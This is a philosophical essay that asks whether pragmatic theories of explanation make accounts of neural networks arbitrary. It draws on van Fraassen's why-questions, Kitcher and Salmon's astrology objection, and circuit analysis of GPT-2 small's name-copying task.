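# Does Pragmatic Explanation Make Neural Network Interpretability Arbitrary?

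## Explanation as an answer to a question

Pragmatic theories of explanation in philosophy hold that an explanation is an answer to somebody's question, so whether something explains depends partly on who is asking and what they already accept. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of machine-learning research, tries to find out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out and which parts of the network implement it. Interpretability researchers also think of their results as answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), for example, starts from the idea that good scientific explanations answer why-questions.

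An engineer, an auditor and a member of the public may want different things explained about the same system, and pragmatic theories, which tie explanation to the questioner, seem well suited to this. However, in 1987 the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that the best-known pragmatic theory lets almost any truth explain almost any other, because it sets no limit on what a questioner may treat as relevant. If they were right, and if accounts of neural networks are explanations in this sense, there might be no fact about which of two rival accounts of a network is correct.

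### Van Fraassen's why-questions

The theory they attacked comes from Bas van Fraassen's book *The Scientific Image*. Earlier philosophers had mostly treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact. For Carl Hempel, explaining an event meant deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, a text from the book, van Fraassen (1980) made explanation a relation among theory, fact and context. On his account, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, which he writes as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained. X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P. R is the relevance relation, which a fact must bear to P and X to count as an answer.

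The contrast class can determine whether an answer explains anything. In the part of the book that begins with the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen asks why Adam ate the apple. If the alternatives are the other fruits in the garden, hunger is no answer, since a pear would have done as well. If the alternative is that Adam hands the apple back to Eve, hunger is a good answer. Another example is a mayor who has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he, of all her sons, has it, his untreated syphilis is an answer. If the question is why he has it and not the other members of his country club, who have all had untreated syphilis too, there is no answer.

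The relevance relation R determines what kind of fact the questioner wants. Van Fraassen's example is a warped electrical conductor. One person wants to know which events led to the warping, so somebody's mistake with a switch is relevant. Another already knows those events and wants to know the standing conditions, such as a magnetic field of a certain strength. A third may want to know what function the warping has in the power station. Formally, a proposition A is relevant to the question if and only if A bears R to the pair (P, X).

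A direct answer then has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it claims that P is true, that every other member of X is false, that A is true, and that A is a reason. For van Fraassen, the last claim means only that A is relevant in this context, or that A bears R to (P, X). It need not involve causes or laws. In his example, someone asks him why he got up at seven. If he thinks the person wants the events that led up to it, he can answer that it was because of the noise the milkman made. If he thinks the person wants a motive, he will not say it was because of the noise, even though the noise was just as real.

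A why-question deserves an answer only if it arises in the context where it is asked. Each context has background knowledge, K, the theories and facts that the questioner and audience accept. The question arises when K implies that P is true and every other proposition in X is false, and K does not imply that every relevant proposition is false. A question can arise even if nobody knows the answer yet. But people who accept that a network printed "John" can reject the question of why it printed "Mary".

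Relevant answers go on to evaluation, which van Fraassen divides into three parts. An audience first asks how probable A is in the light of K, and throws A out if K implies that it is false. It then asks how far A favours P over the rest of X. K as a whole is no help with this, because K already includes P, so the audience has to set aside some of what it knows and work with a remainder, K(Q). Van Fraassen admits that neither he nor his rivals can say much about how to select that remainder, and he leaves it to context. A gets the highest marks if K(Q) and A together imply P and rule out the alternatives. Failing that, A should shift the odds towards P, which it can do even while it lowers P's own probability. In his illustration ten outcomes in a thousand lead the field at 0.099 each, and after the answer one of them stands at 0.090 with every rival close to zero. (His printed figures for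 the second stage add up to about 0.1 instead of 1, but sharing out the missing probability would still leave each rival below 0.001.)

Finally, the audience compares A with the other available answers, one of which may make A irrelevant. Van Fraassen's example is a university that admits a smaller share of women than of men. Each department admits men and women at about the same rate, but women tend to apply to departments with low admission rates. Janet's sex seems to explain why the university rejected her, but once we know that she applied in history, her sex makes no further difference to her chances. Her choice of department "screens off" her sex. This comparison covers only facts that already bear R to the topic, so a fact outside that relation cannot displace an answer, however strong the statistics. The choice of R therefore matters a great deal, and the definition does not restrict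 which relation R may be.

### Circuits, interventions and the Mary-and-John task

A language model such as GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a possible next token. GPT-2 small computes these scores in twelve layers. An activation is an intermediate value that some part of the network computes on a particular input. The parts that matter most here are the attention heads, twelve in each layer, which carry information from some positions in the text to others. A head "attends" to a word when it takes most of its information from that word's position.

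One much-used test case is indirect object identification. The input is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this pattern. It scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and by 3.56 logits on average. They then looked for a circuit, a part of the network that produces this behaviour, and settled on 26 of the 144 attention heads. On their account, the circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads, which now attend to "Mary", copy that name to the output. This account is mechanistic in the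 full sense because it specifies an algorithm and where in the network the algorithm runs.

The evidence for such an account comes from interventions, in which researchers set an internal value and watch what changes downstream. An ablation removes a part's contribution. A crude ablation sets the part's activation to zero, but zero is arbitrary and later parts may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues therefore substituted the part's mean activation over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This keeps what such sentences have in common, such as their grammar, and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Patching instead replaces a part's activation with the one it takes on another input. Wang and colleagues found the Name Mover Heads when they patched the output of certain late heads with values from sentences about other people and the right name's lead shrank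 sharply.

Behavioural faithfulness is agreement between an account's outputs and the network's. Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside their circuit and found that the remainder kept 87% of the original lead. Causal faithfulness also requires the account and the network to agree on what happens when someone intervenes on the internal parts. If the Name Mover Heads alone supplied "Mary", ablating them would ruin the performance. When the researchers ablated them, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without the backups had come about as close to the network's output as the full one did, so comparing outputs with the circuit intact would not have exposed the omission. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes similar redundancy in another model, where for some prompts a small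 circuit reproduces the prediction, yet ablating that circuit leaves much of the prediction in place.

Even the full circuit failed the hardest version of the test. Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets of heads to ablate in circuit and network alike, and found some after which the two differed by up to 3.09 logits, nearly the whole of the original lead. (Where an account consists of an algorithm, such a test also needs an alignment map, a translation of activations into the algorithm's variables, and researchers score the agreement as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of matched interventions after which both give the same output.)

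A high average agreement on outputs can hide cases where the circuit and the network disagree. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 26 heads, separating the sentences that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit gave the network's answer on 99.5% of the sentences the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The network erred on just 884 of 100,000 sentences, so these errors barely affect the average. The circuit is a fairly good account of how the network succeeds, but it leaves out most of what makes the network fail. When Zhang and colleagues restored some of the missing heads at selected positions, the share of errors the circuit reproduced on fresh sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

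### One question, three audiences

Suppose an engineer, an auditor and a user all ask why the network continued the sentence with "Mary". The words are the same and so is the topic P. The engineer asks ⟨P, X₁, R₁⟩, the auditor ⟨P, X₁, R₂⟩ and the user ⟨P, X₂, R₃⟩:

| Who asks | Contrast class | Relevance relation: A must give | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | X₁: "Mary" or "John" | R₁: internal parts whose ablation or patching changes which name wins | Because the Name Mover Heads copied "Mary", after the S-Inhibition Heads had turned them away from "John" |
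| Auditor | X₁: "Mary" or "John" | R₂: a feature of the input on which the choice depends, across many sentences | Because "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once |
| User | X₂: "Mary" or any other word | R₃: a reason why the word fits the sentence | Because John is the one giving, so the drink goes to Mary |

The engineer and the auditor share a contrast class and differ only in R. The auditor's answer has its own evidence. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, so that both names occurred twice, the network scored the wrong name higher in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary sentences. Someone who has to approve the system would want to know that, and could use it without knowing what a Name Mover Head is.

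The user's contrast class changes the fact that needs explaining. GPT-2 small almost always scores "Mary" above "John", but on average it gives the right name a probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over the whole vocabulary. A difference of this sort may also be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. The 26-head circuit does not explain the user's contrast very well, because mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, including the fact that a head is outputting a name at all. The user's preferred answer would be just as true of a network that reached "Mary" in a quite different way, so it would be a mistake to take it as a description of the computation.

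Van Fraassen borrows a similar case from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a fatal road accident, the physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defect in the brakes, and the civic planner tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen adds that one cannot simply combine these answers, because the planner holds the state of the car fixed and imagines different shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and imagines better brakes. Similarly, the engineer holds the sentence fixed and varies the network, while the auditor does the reverse. If the experiments are sound, their answers are still all true.

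### Different questions, different relevance, different truths

Three claims about audiences are easy to confuse. The first, that audiences ask different questions, is true and doesn't make explanation arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* points out that a traditional theory like Hempel's can accept it. One person may want an explanation of the photoelectric effect and another of the bending of starlight, but their interests don't affect what explains either phenomenon. Choosing a topic and a contrast class is part of choosing which question to ask.

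The claim that audiences decide what is relevant is much stronger. On van Fraassen's theory, even when P and X are settled, whether A explains P still depends on R, which comes from the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the real threat to traditional theories. The engineer and the auditor are a mild case because both of their relevance relations pick out things the network's output actually depends on, but nothing in the triple requires a relevance relation to do so.

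For van Fraassen, a direct answer is true only if A is true, so audiences do not decide what is true. An interest in Name Mover Heads will not make a head attend to "Mary" if it attends to "John".

Kitcher and Salmon object to the claim about relevance. They argue that if R is unrestricted, one can define an "astral influence" by which the stars explain a death. But the objection also threatens truth. In a mechanistic account, the claim that the network answers "Mary" *because* of what certain heads do goes beyond the separate facts about each head. If "because" means only that those facts bear R to the topic, then whoever picks R also decides whether the account is true. The activations would be the same whichever R was picked, and there would be no further fact about which of them produced the answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn against explanations that seem plausible but match nothing inside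 the model. If R is unrestricted, someone who gave such an explanation could put some true statement about the network in it and choose a relation that makes the statement count as explanatory.

Van Fraassen did intend a limit. In the same earlier pages as Hanson's accident, he writes that a factor is relevant to an explanation only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context then determines which of the scientifically relevant factors count. Medicine and mechanics identify those factors for a road accident, but it is less clear what identifies them for a neural network. Interventions are the obvious candidate, but their results depend on how one intervenes. On a scale where 1 means a full match with the network's average lead for the right name, Zhang and colleagues scored the 26 heads at 0.956 under mean ablation, at 0.906 with replacement values trained to imitate the network, and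 at 0.644 when they filled in the rest of the network with activations from another sentence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a replacement value so far from the heads' normal output that the test could no longer rank one set of heads above another. Someone has to decide which of these tests bears on whether the circuit explains "Mary", and that is already a decision about R.

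## Explaining Kennedy's death by the stars

Kitcher and Salmon, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), thought the theory of why-questions was a good theory of the pragmatics of explanation, that is, of how context settles what someone is asking and what they need to hear. They denied that pragmatics alone could account for explanation. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, part of a 1989 history of the subject, Salmon admits that he had studied van Fraassen's book with some care for five years without noticing anything wrong with R. The problem came up in a discussion with Kitcher. Salmon thinks van Fraassen's informal remarks had hidden it. Van Fraassen writes about relying on scientific theories and not on old wives' tales, so a reader easily assumes that his formal definitions contain the same restriction, but they don't.

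### A relation with one member

In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs. "Taller than" is the set of all pairs in which the first thing is taller than the second. The pairs need not have anything in common, so even a set containing one arbitrary pair is a relation.

Two years after the joint article, Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, used this fact to put the argument in a few lines. Take any two true propositions, A and B. Kitcher leaves them as letters, but for illustration let A be "OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019" and B be "GPT-2 small continued the sentence with 'Mary'". To make A explain B, he needs a why-question that has B as its topic and A as an answer. Van Fraassen's definitions let him build one:

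1. The topic is B.
2. The contrast class is X = {B, not-B}.
3. The relevance relation is R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}, which holds between A and the pair (B, X) and between nothing else.

The conditions on a direct answer all hold. B is true, not-B is false, A is true, and A bears R to (B, X) because we just defined R that way. So "GPT-2 small continued with 'Mary' because OpenAI released it in 2019" is a direct answer, and the only one, since nothing else bears R to anything.

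The question also arises whenever the background knowledge K implies B, unless K also implies that A, the only proposition bearing R, is false. Since A is true, K could imply that A is false only if K contained a mistake, and Kitcher adds a proviso to exclude such cases. People in the context don't need to know that A is true or to have ever thought about it.

Since A and B were arbitrary, any truth can be the sole explanation of any other truth, given a context in which people accept the second one. Nobody has ever asked such a question, but if the only thing wrong with it is that nobody cares to ask it, then relevance depends on what people care about, and Kitcher and Salmon's complaint stands.

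### The astrologer's answer

Kitcher and Salmon's other example uses a relation that some people really believe in, so it is harder to dismiss than an obviously contrived relation with one member. Someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The topic is that he died on that day. The contrast class contains, for each day of 1963, the proposition that he died on that day, plus the proposition that he survived the year. The relevance relation is astral influence. The answer, A, is a true description of the positions of the sun, moon, planets and stars when Kennedy was born. The person who gives it holds an astrological theory which implies that, given A, Kennedy was certain or very likely to die on 22 November 1963.

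The astrological explanation of Kennedy's death has the same form as a respectable one. Salmon introduces van Fraassen's notation with the question of why a Bunsen flame turned yellow. The contrast class contains the other colours, R is the relation of cause to effect, and the answer is that someone put rock salt, a sodium compound, in the flame. The Kennedy case differs in kind only in the relation R.

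Salmon argues that the astrologer's answer gets the highest possible rating on van Fraassen's criteria for telling good answers from bad ones. The first criterion is how probable A is, and astronomical records make it practically certain. The second is how far A favours 22 November over the other dates, and the astrologer can derive the date from A. (Explanations come after the event, so Salmon assumes the astrologer is ingenious enough to arrive at the right day.) The third is whether there is a better answer. None can be more probable than one we know to be true, and if the sky at birth is the main thing that determines a person's fate, no other fact makes it irrelevant. The obvious competitor is that somebody shot Kennedy, but the shot does not bear the relation of astral influence to his death, so it does not count as an answer to this question and cannot displace the astrologer's.

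Salmon treats favouring rather quickly. Van Fraassen measures it against K(Q), a selection from the context's background knowledge. If the audience shares the astrologer's theory, the theory is in K and the answer gets its high mark. If the audience accepts only modern science, K(Q) contains no astrology, and the sky at Kennedy's birth makes 22 November no likelier a date for his death than any other day, so the answer rightly gets a bad mark.

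This is only limited help to van Fraassen, because judging the answer poor does not make the question illegitimate. By his definitions, the astrologer has still given an explanation, though a poor one, and as long as R is astral influence, the gunshot does not count as a competing answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought the question should be rejected.

The astrologer can also raise his mark without any astrology. Suppose he adds to A the statement "either the sky was not like that when Kennedy was born, or Kennedy died on 22 November 1963". The addition is true because its second half is true. Neither A nor the addition implies the topic alone, but together they do, and because people die only once, they also rule out every other date. The longer answer therefore favours the topic as strongly as possible, whatever the audience believes about the stars. This is a cheat, because the longer answer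 amounts to A plus the fact that needed explaining. In a footnote, van Fraassen warns that the truth of the topic must stay out of the background assumptions, or the account of explanation becomes trivial, but he makes no similar rule for answers. According to Salmon, the 1987 article contains a formal proof that any true proposition can be an indispensable part of an explanation that gets the highest marks.

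A rule against answers that covertly include the topic would be hard to write, because many good scientific explanations also imply what they explain. The rule would have to allow an answer that derives the topic using the laws of optics but exclude one that derives it using "either not A, or B". That requires an account of what a law is, and philosophers had been trying to agree on one since the 1940s without success.

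Salmon also objects to the kind of probability used to judge favouring. He thinks van Fraassen prefers personal probabilities, or degrees of belief. But learning what the sky looked like at Kennedy's birth would make a sincere believer in astrology much more confident in 22 November as the date of his death. On that reading, a high mark for favouring reflects what the believer already thought was relevant.

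### What it costs to restrict R

The natural fix is to add a condition to van Fraassen's list requiring R to be a relevance relation. Salmon suggests this himself and shows that it causes a lot of trouble, because we then have to say what a relevance relation is.

Deducing a fact is not enough to explain it. From "Horace is a member of the Greenbury School Board" and "all members of the Greenbury School Board are bald" we can deduce that Horace is bald, but his membership doesn't explain his baldness. Hempel's solution was to require a law of nature among the premises. Kitcher shows that van Fraassen's framework can easily include this requirement by letting R hold between A and (B, X) whenever A contains a law, A implies B and the falsity of the other alternatives, and the implication would fail without the law. But this definition of R has the same problems as Hempel's account, which, for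 example, allows the length of a shadow to explain the height of the tower that casts it.

Statistical relevance, which Salmon once regarded as the key to explanation, runs into the problem of choosing K(Q). Hempel faced a version of this problem, as did Salmon in his earlier theory. Van Fraassen leaves the choice to context, which in Salmon's view does not solve the problem.

Van Fraassen has a special reason to resist any restriction on relevance relations. He is a constructive empiricist, so he thinks that accepting a scientific theory involves believing only that it is right about what we can observe. A theory's other merits, such as simplicity and explanatory power, give us reasons to use it but no extra reason to think it true. But if some relevance relations are genuine and others are not, regardless of anyone's interests, then a theory that picks out the genuine ones has a merit beyond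 fitting the observations. In the abstract of their article, Kitcher and Salmon say that avoiding an "anything goes" theory means accepting an objective virtue of theories distinct from "their saving of the phenomena".

So van Fraassen seems to face a dilemma. If he leaves R free, anything explains anything, but to restrict it he has to admit something objective that his philosophy of science was designed to do without. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) quotes the philosopher Alan Richardson's summary of the charge, that the theory "either relies covertly on scientific realism or trivializes scientific explanation".

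The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. Kitcher's construction shows that R needs a restriction, but nothing so far shows that the restriction must come from something deeper than accepted science. Van Fraassen's defenders direct their reply at this second claim.

### The reply from accepted theory

Richardson gave the reply in a 1992 talk and published an article on the subject, *Explanation* (1995). Lloyd and Anderson developed it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993), and Cani took it up much later. All of them rely on van Fraassen's remark about scientific relevance, which Lloyd and Anderson read as setting two limits. The theories that scientists accept at the time fix the range of relevant factors, and the questioner's interests select from that range. Astrology is not an accepted theory, so the question about Kennedy and the stars fails before anyone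 evaluates an answer to it. Lloyd and Anderson call it a "basic logical error" to worry about how van Fraassen would grade an answer to a question that everybody rejects. Richardson adds that the rule "disallows Kitcher and Salmon's silly relations", which would cover the relation with one member. No accepted theory of language models treats a release date as a reason for printing "Mary".

This is convincing as an account of what van Fraassen intended, and Salmon says that he was plainly not proposing an "anything goes" theory. It is less clear that the theory as he wrote it contains the limit. Kitcher and Salmon quoted the sentence about scientific relevance and took it to be about how answers are evaluated. Lloyd and Anderson consider this a misreading, but one passage supports it. When van Fraassen introduces the relevance relation, R, with his example of the warped conductor, he says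 that a request for the events leading up to the warping allows even "spells cast by witches" to count as relevant, because answers are evaluated later. On this description, R lets in nearly everything, and scientific standards apply only when the answers are evaluated.

For witches this does no harm. We know from science that no witch cast an effective spell on the conductor, so anyone who grades the answer can reject it as false. But the planets really were where the astrologer says, so the astrologer's answer is true but irrelevant, and only a test of relevance can exclude it. If nobody applies such a test when the question is posed, the answer will pass.

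Cani's version of the reply is that the Kennedy question cannot arise because K contains no astrological theory. But on van Fraassen's definition, a question fails to arise if K implies that it has no true answer. For that, K would have to imply that there is no astral influence, and lacking a theory of it is not enough. Modern science arguably does imply this, in which case Cani's conclusion about Kennedy holds for a slightly different reason. Lloyd and Anderson are more careful. They point out that showing a question does not arise takes a strong premise, and they allow that a scientist shouldn't directly answer some questions that do arise.

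None of this rules out the relation with one member. Physics cannot imply that nothing bears R to (B, X) when R is by definition a set that contains ⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩. Excluding that relation requires a separate rule, roughly that A may bear R to (P, X) only if A is among the factors relevant to P according to accepted science. With such a rule, the construction fails. Richardson, Lloyd and Anderson think that van Fraassen already had the rule, and Kitcher and Salmon think he needed to add it. For our purposes, who is right matters less than what kind of relevance the rule provides.

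### Relevant according to whom?

The rule does stop individual questioners from deciding what is relevant. An astrologer in a modern hospital can't make the stars relevant to a death by being interested in them. But relevance now depends on what a community accepts, as the rule's defenders openly acknowledge. Cani says there should be no difficulty in admitting astral influence as a relevance relation in a context where people treat an astrological theory as valid. Lloyd and Anderson agree that van Fraassen's account does not require everyone at all times to reject the Kennedy question, and that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astral influence ought not to reject the question.

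How large must the community be? In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen remarks that he knows enough astrology to hold a conversation with an enthusiast in which astrological theory guides how they use terms and what inferences they may draw. He compares this temporary suspension of disbelief to discussing whether a character in a Renoir film was really seduced. He would presumably deny that the conversation produces scientific explanations. But then much depends on which communities count as scientific, and the formal theory does not settle that.

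In an example from Lloyd and Anderson, only one person in a group has developed lung cancer. Bill asks why it was that person, and wants an answer about smoking history. Jane, who accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking is relevant, answers that the patient smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick says that smoking has nothing to do with it, because his tarot reader told him so. On Lloyd and Anderson's view, this doesn't entitle Dick to reject the question, only to say that he doesn't know the answer. So they don't let people believe whatever they like. But if Dick justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking is irrelevant, he could justifiably reject the question, while Jane could justifiably answer it. A realist will object that smoking either contributed to this cancer or it didn't, so either Dick or Jane is wrong.

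Lloyd and Anderson have a good answer to the realist. We can find out what is objectively relevant only through our best theories. Salmon wanted to secure objectivity with Peter Railton's notion of an ideal explanatory text, a complete account of everything relevant to an event, but nobody can consult such a text. Kitcher and Salmon justify rejecting the astrological question by appealing to "the context of twentieth-century science". They even suggest that the set of genuine relevance relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development. In practice, then, they and van Fraassen would reject the same questions and accept the same answers. Lloyd and Anderson conclude that the realist's extra commitment makes no difference to how people explain things.

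The argument is right about how we find out what is relevant, but it does not show that being relevant is only a matter of being backed by an accepted theory. Kepler thought that any adequate theory of the heavens should explain why there are exactly six planets, and Newton declined to explain this. Newton and his contemporaries thought his theory incomplete without a cause of gravity, and later physicists gradually stopped asking for one. It makes sense to ask whether each community was right to accept some questions and drop others. Kepler's mistake is easy to identify, since there are more than six planets. A pragmatist can agree by relying on present-day astronomy, but this reply requires a well-established theory. Where there is one, the two sides differ only about what "objective" means, and Lloyd and Anderson are probably right that a theory of explanation can't settle that disagreement.

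### When the arithmetic is all we have

No experiment has settled whether the reply works for neural networks, so it remains a matter of argument. Kitcher, Salmon and their critics were writing about science in general.

In one respect, we can know a network more completely than a physician can know a patient. Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small, feed in the sentence about Mary and John, and recompute every activation and score. This gives us good grounds to reject the network's equivalent of astrology, which would explain the output by the model's release date. An unrestricted R would allow that explanation, but the date does not occur anywhere in the calculation. With the same weights and the same sentence, the network would print "Mary" if OpenAI had released it in another year or never. History may well be relevant to how the weights came to have their values, but that is a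 different question.

Serious disagreements about networks are rarely of this kind, because the rival accounts usually all refer to things that happen in the computation. They differ over which parts to treat as units. A neuron is a single number in a layer of activations. A direction is a weighted combination of many of these numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before", that researchers take the network to represent, often along a direction. Once someone has specified any of these units precisely, we can calculate its value from the activations, but the calculation doesn't settle which units belong in an explanation.

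A made-up example shows the difficulty. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, and the next step adds them to get 4. If we describe the layer neuron by neuron, both activations matter, because setting the first to zero lowers the output to 1 and setting the second to zero lowers it to 3. But we can also describe the layer by the sum of its activations, 4, and their difference, 2. Then only the sum matters. If we set the difference to zero and keep the sum at 4, the activations become 2 and 2, and the output stays at 4. Both descriptions are true, and they give the same output for every possible intervention. However, the output depends on two parts of the layer under the first description and one part under the second, and nothing in the addition favours either description.

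Real networks provide somewhat more guidance than this about which parts to treat as units. Many apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which is a reason to treat individual neurons, rather than arbitrary mixtures of them, as units. The designers of GPT-2 small also built its attention heads as separate parts. But the parts that engineers found convenient to build may not be the ones that best explain what the network learned to do.

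Van Fraassen's defenders would tell us to consult accepted theory. Taken strictly, their rule makes a factor relevant only if an accepted theory treats it as relevant. No accepted theory specifies which units above the level of arithmetic explain a language model's outputs, so we should then reject every question that asks for an answer in terms of heads or features, including the engineer's question about why GPT-2 small wrote "Mary". Lloyd and Anderson's treatment of Dick and the tarot reader suggests a more lenient rule, on which we may reject a question only if our theories rule out the relevance relation. But no accepted theory rules out neurons, directions or features, so we couldn't reject any of these questions. Taking the arithmetic itself as the accepted theory doesn't help. All 144 attention heads feed into the calculation, so all would be relevant, and we could no longer say why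 an account should single out the Name Mover Heads.

Kennedy's death is different because established sciences lie between fundamental physics and the event. A complete description of the particles in Dallas that day would not mention bullets or wounds, but we know from ballistics and medicine to look for them. Cani borrows a similar case from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Ernest Rutherford explained how atoms scatter alpha particles by describing the structure of the atom, and physicists accepted this as the right sort of answer partly because they already agreed that the microscopic structure of matter should explain such effects. Researchers who study neural networks have the equivalent of particle physics, but they don't yet have an equivalent of medicine to guide what they look for.

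Researchers broadly agree that a part is relevant to an output if changing the part changes the output, and this shared method is the best objection to the argument so far. It restricts R without depending on anyone's interests, and it excludes the release date and nearly everything else that Kitcher's construction would allow. But interventions can show what depends on what only after researchers have chosen which units to change and what values to give them. In the made-up layer, resetting a neuron and resetting the difference are equally legitimate, and they give different results about what matters. An alignment map brings back the same freedom, because an unrestricted map could match a network to an algorithm it never learned.

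The gap may be temporary. Medicine once lacked germ theory, and if researchers come to agree on the right units for networks, the reply from accepted theory will work as well for GPT-2 small as it does for Kennedy's death. Until then, someone who follows Lloyd and Anderson's rule and has to choose between an account in terms of heads and one in terms of directions should say "I don't know". This is better than trivialisation, which would make each account correct for whoever picked the right R. But researchers who want to do better can't base their preference for one kind of unit on a theory they have yet to accept. If they all settled on features because the software for finding them was cheap and easy to run, there would be an accepted theory and the rule would be satisfied, but Kitcher and Salmon would still want to know whether features were the right thing to look for.

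## The tower and its shadow: relevance and interest

Van Fraassen had a reason for leaving relevance to context: he thought it solved an old puzzle that philosophers call the problem of asymmetry. Suppose a tower of height h stands on level ground and the sun is at an angle α above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the length of the tower's shadow is

l = h / tan α

If the tower is 175 feet tall and the angle is 30°, tan α is about 0.577 and the shadow is about 303 feet long. We can also use the formula to deduce the tower's height from the shadow's length and the angle. Both deductions rely on the same law, so Hempel's account doesn't distinguish them. But most people would say that the height explains the shadow and not the other way around. Cani repeats an example of van Fraassen's from cosmology. General relativity implies that the universe is expanding if and only if distant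 light sources show redshift (a shift towards longer wavelengths), yet the expansion explains the redshift and not vice versa.

Realists such as Salmon say that causes explain their effects and never the reverse. Van Fraassen thought the asymmetry came from the relevance relation, R, which context determines. If so, a change of context should sometimes reverse it, and he wrote a story in which this seems to happen.

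In van Fraassen's story, the narrator is having tea with an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower creeps across the terrace. He asks why the tower must have such a long shadow. The Chevalier says that he built it in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor of his had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet tall because she would have been 175 years old that year. The sun and the laws of optics do the rest. That night a housemaid tells the narrator a different story. The tower marks the spot where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset, so the tower had to be that tall. (The housemaid then leaves through the wall.)

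If she is right, a good answer to why the tower is 175 feet tall looks like "because a tower of that height casts a shadow long enough to reach the terrace". The contrast class contains towers of other heights in other places, and the relevance relation R is what Salmon calls intentional relevance.

Salmon objected that the Chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length explains the height, and he refused to let effects explain their causes even where people act on purpose. Cani reports Kitcher's complaint that the story doesn't address the original puzzle. That puzzle concerned a single argument, from the shadow, the angle and the laws of optics to the height of the tower. Van Fraassen needed a context in which that argument explains the height, but the housemaid's explanation uses a different argument, with the Chevalier's intentions among its premises.

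We can check who is right by changing the story. Suppose the Chevalier forgot about a hill to the west, and the shadow never reaches the terrace at sunset. His vow would still explain why he made the tower 175 feet tall, but the shadow on the terrace could not, because there would be none.

Cani defends van Fraassen by pointing out that both answers rely on causal relevance. In the Chevalier's version, the height of the tower and the position of the sun produce the shadow. In the housemaid's version, the Chevalier's intention settled where the shadow had to fall, and that determined the height. The questioner wanted something different each time, and the second context did not rule out facts about the builder's purposes. Cani concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the problem as Hempel's critics posed it, but thinks he reinterpreted it and solved the new version.

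This concession covers most of what was in dispute. If both answers are causal, they share the same causal order, in which the vow led to the tower and the tower casts the shadow. The two questions are about different parts of that sequence, and the change of context doesn't reverse it.

The same reply covers explanations that cite a function. Van Fraassen notes that we can answer "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" with "because the heart pumps it" or with "to bring oxygen to every part of the body tissue". The second answer seems to explain circulation by its effect, but a biologist can restate it as a claim about ancestors that survived because their blood carried oxygen. Similarly, someone may say that an attention head copies names because copying names improves the network's predictions. The improvement comes after the copying, so it can't be the cause. The head has its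 weights because, during training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusted them in directions that reduced the network's errors on earlier text.

### Railton's ideal explanatory text

Salmon wanted to keep van Fraassen's insights about context without letting context decide what is relevant, so he used the idea of an ideal explanatory text from a 1981 article by Railton. The text for an event would describe every link in the causal network that led to it and derive the laws involved from deeper theory, at every level from subatomic particles upwards. Nobody will ever write such a text, and Railton doesn't think anyone should try. He wants scientists to be able, in principle, to write any part that someone asks for. A chemist may have no interest in where her reagents came from, but a cosmologist or a geologist can fill in that part.

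An actual explanation gives explanatory information, which is information about what the ideal text contains. A remark that rules out a few possibilities about the text explains something, though less than a detailed account of a mechanism does. The questioner's interests and background knowledge determine which part of the text is worth describing. Salmon summarizes this by calling relevance "a matter of objective fact" and salience a matter of personal or social interest.

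On this view, the ideal text for the tower's height includes the Chevalier's vow, the masons and the price of stone, but not the shadow, which fell after the tower was finished. The text for Kennedy's death does not include the stars at his birth, and an astrologer's interest in them cannot add them. In the case of "Mary" and "John", the engineer and the auditor would be reading different parts of the same text. Salmon hoped that Railton's distinction would end much of the long dispute between philosophers who stressed the pragmatics of explanation and those who stressed its objectivity.

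Lloyd and Anderson target this text when they argue that realism makes no difference in practice. When scientists decide which requests for explanation to accept, give explanations, and judge how good those explanations are, they know the text only through the theories they accept. Railton himself admits that we often can't say how much explanatory information an explanation carries, since we don't fully know what the text looks like. Anything the text could contribute is therefore already in the background knowledge, K.

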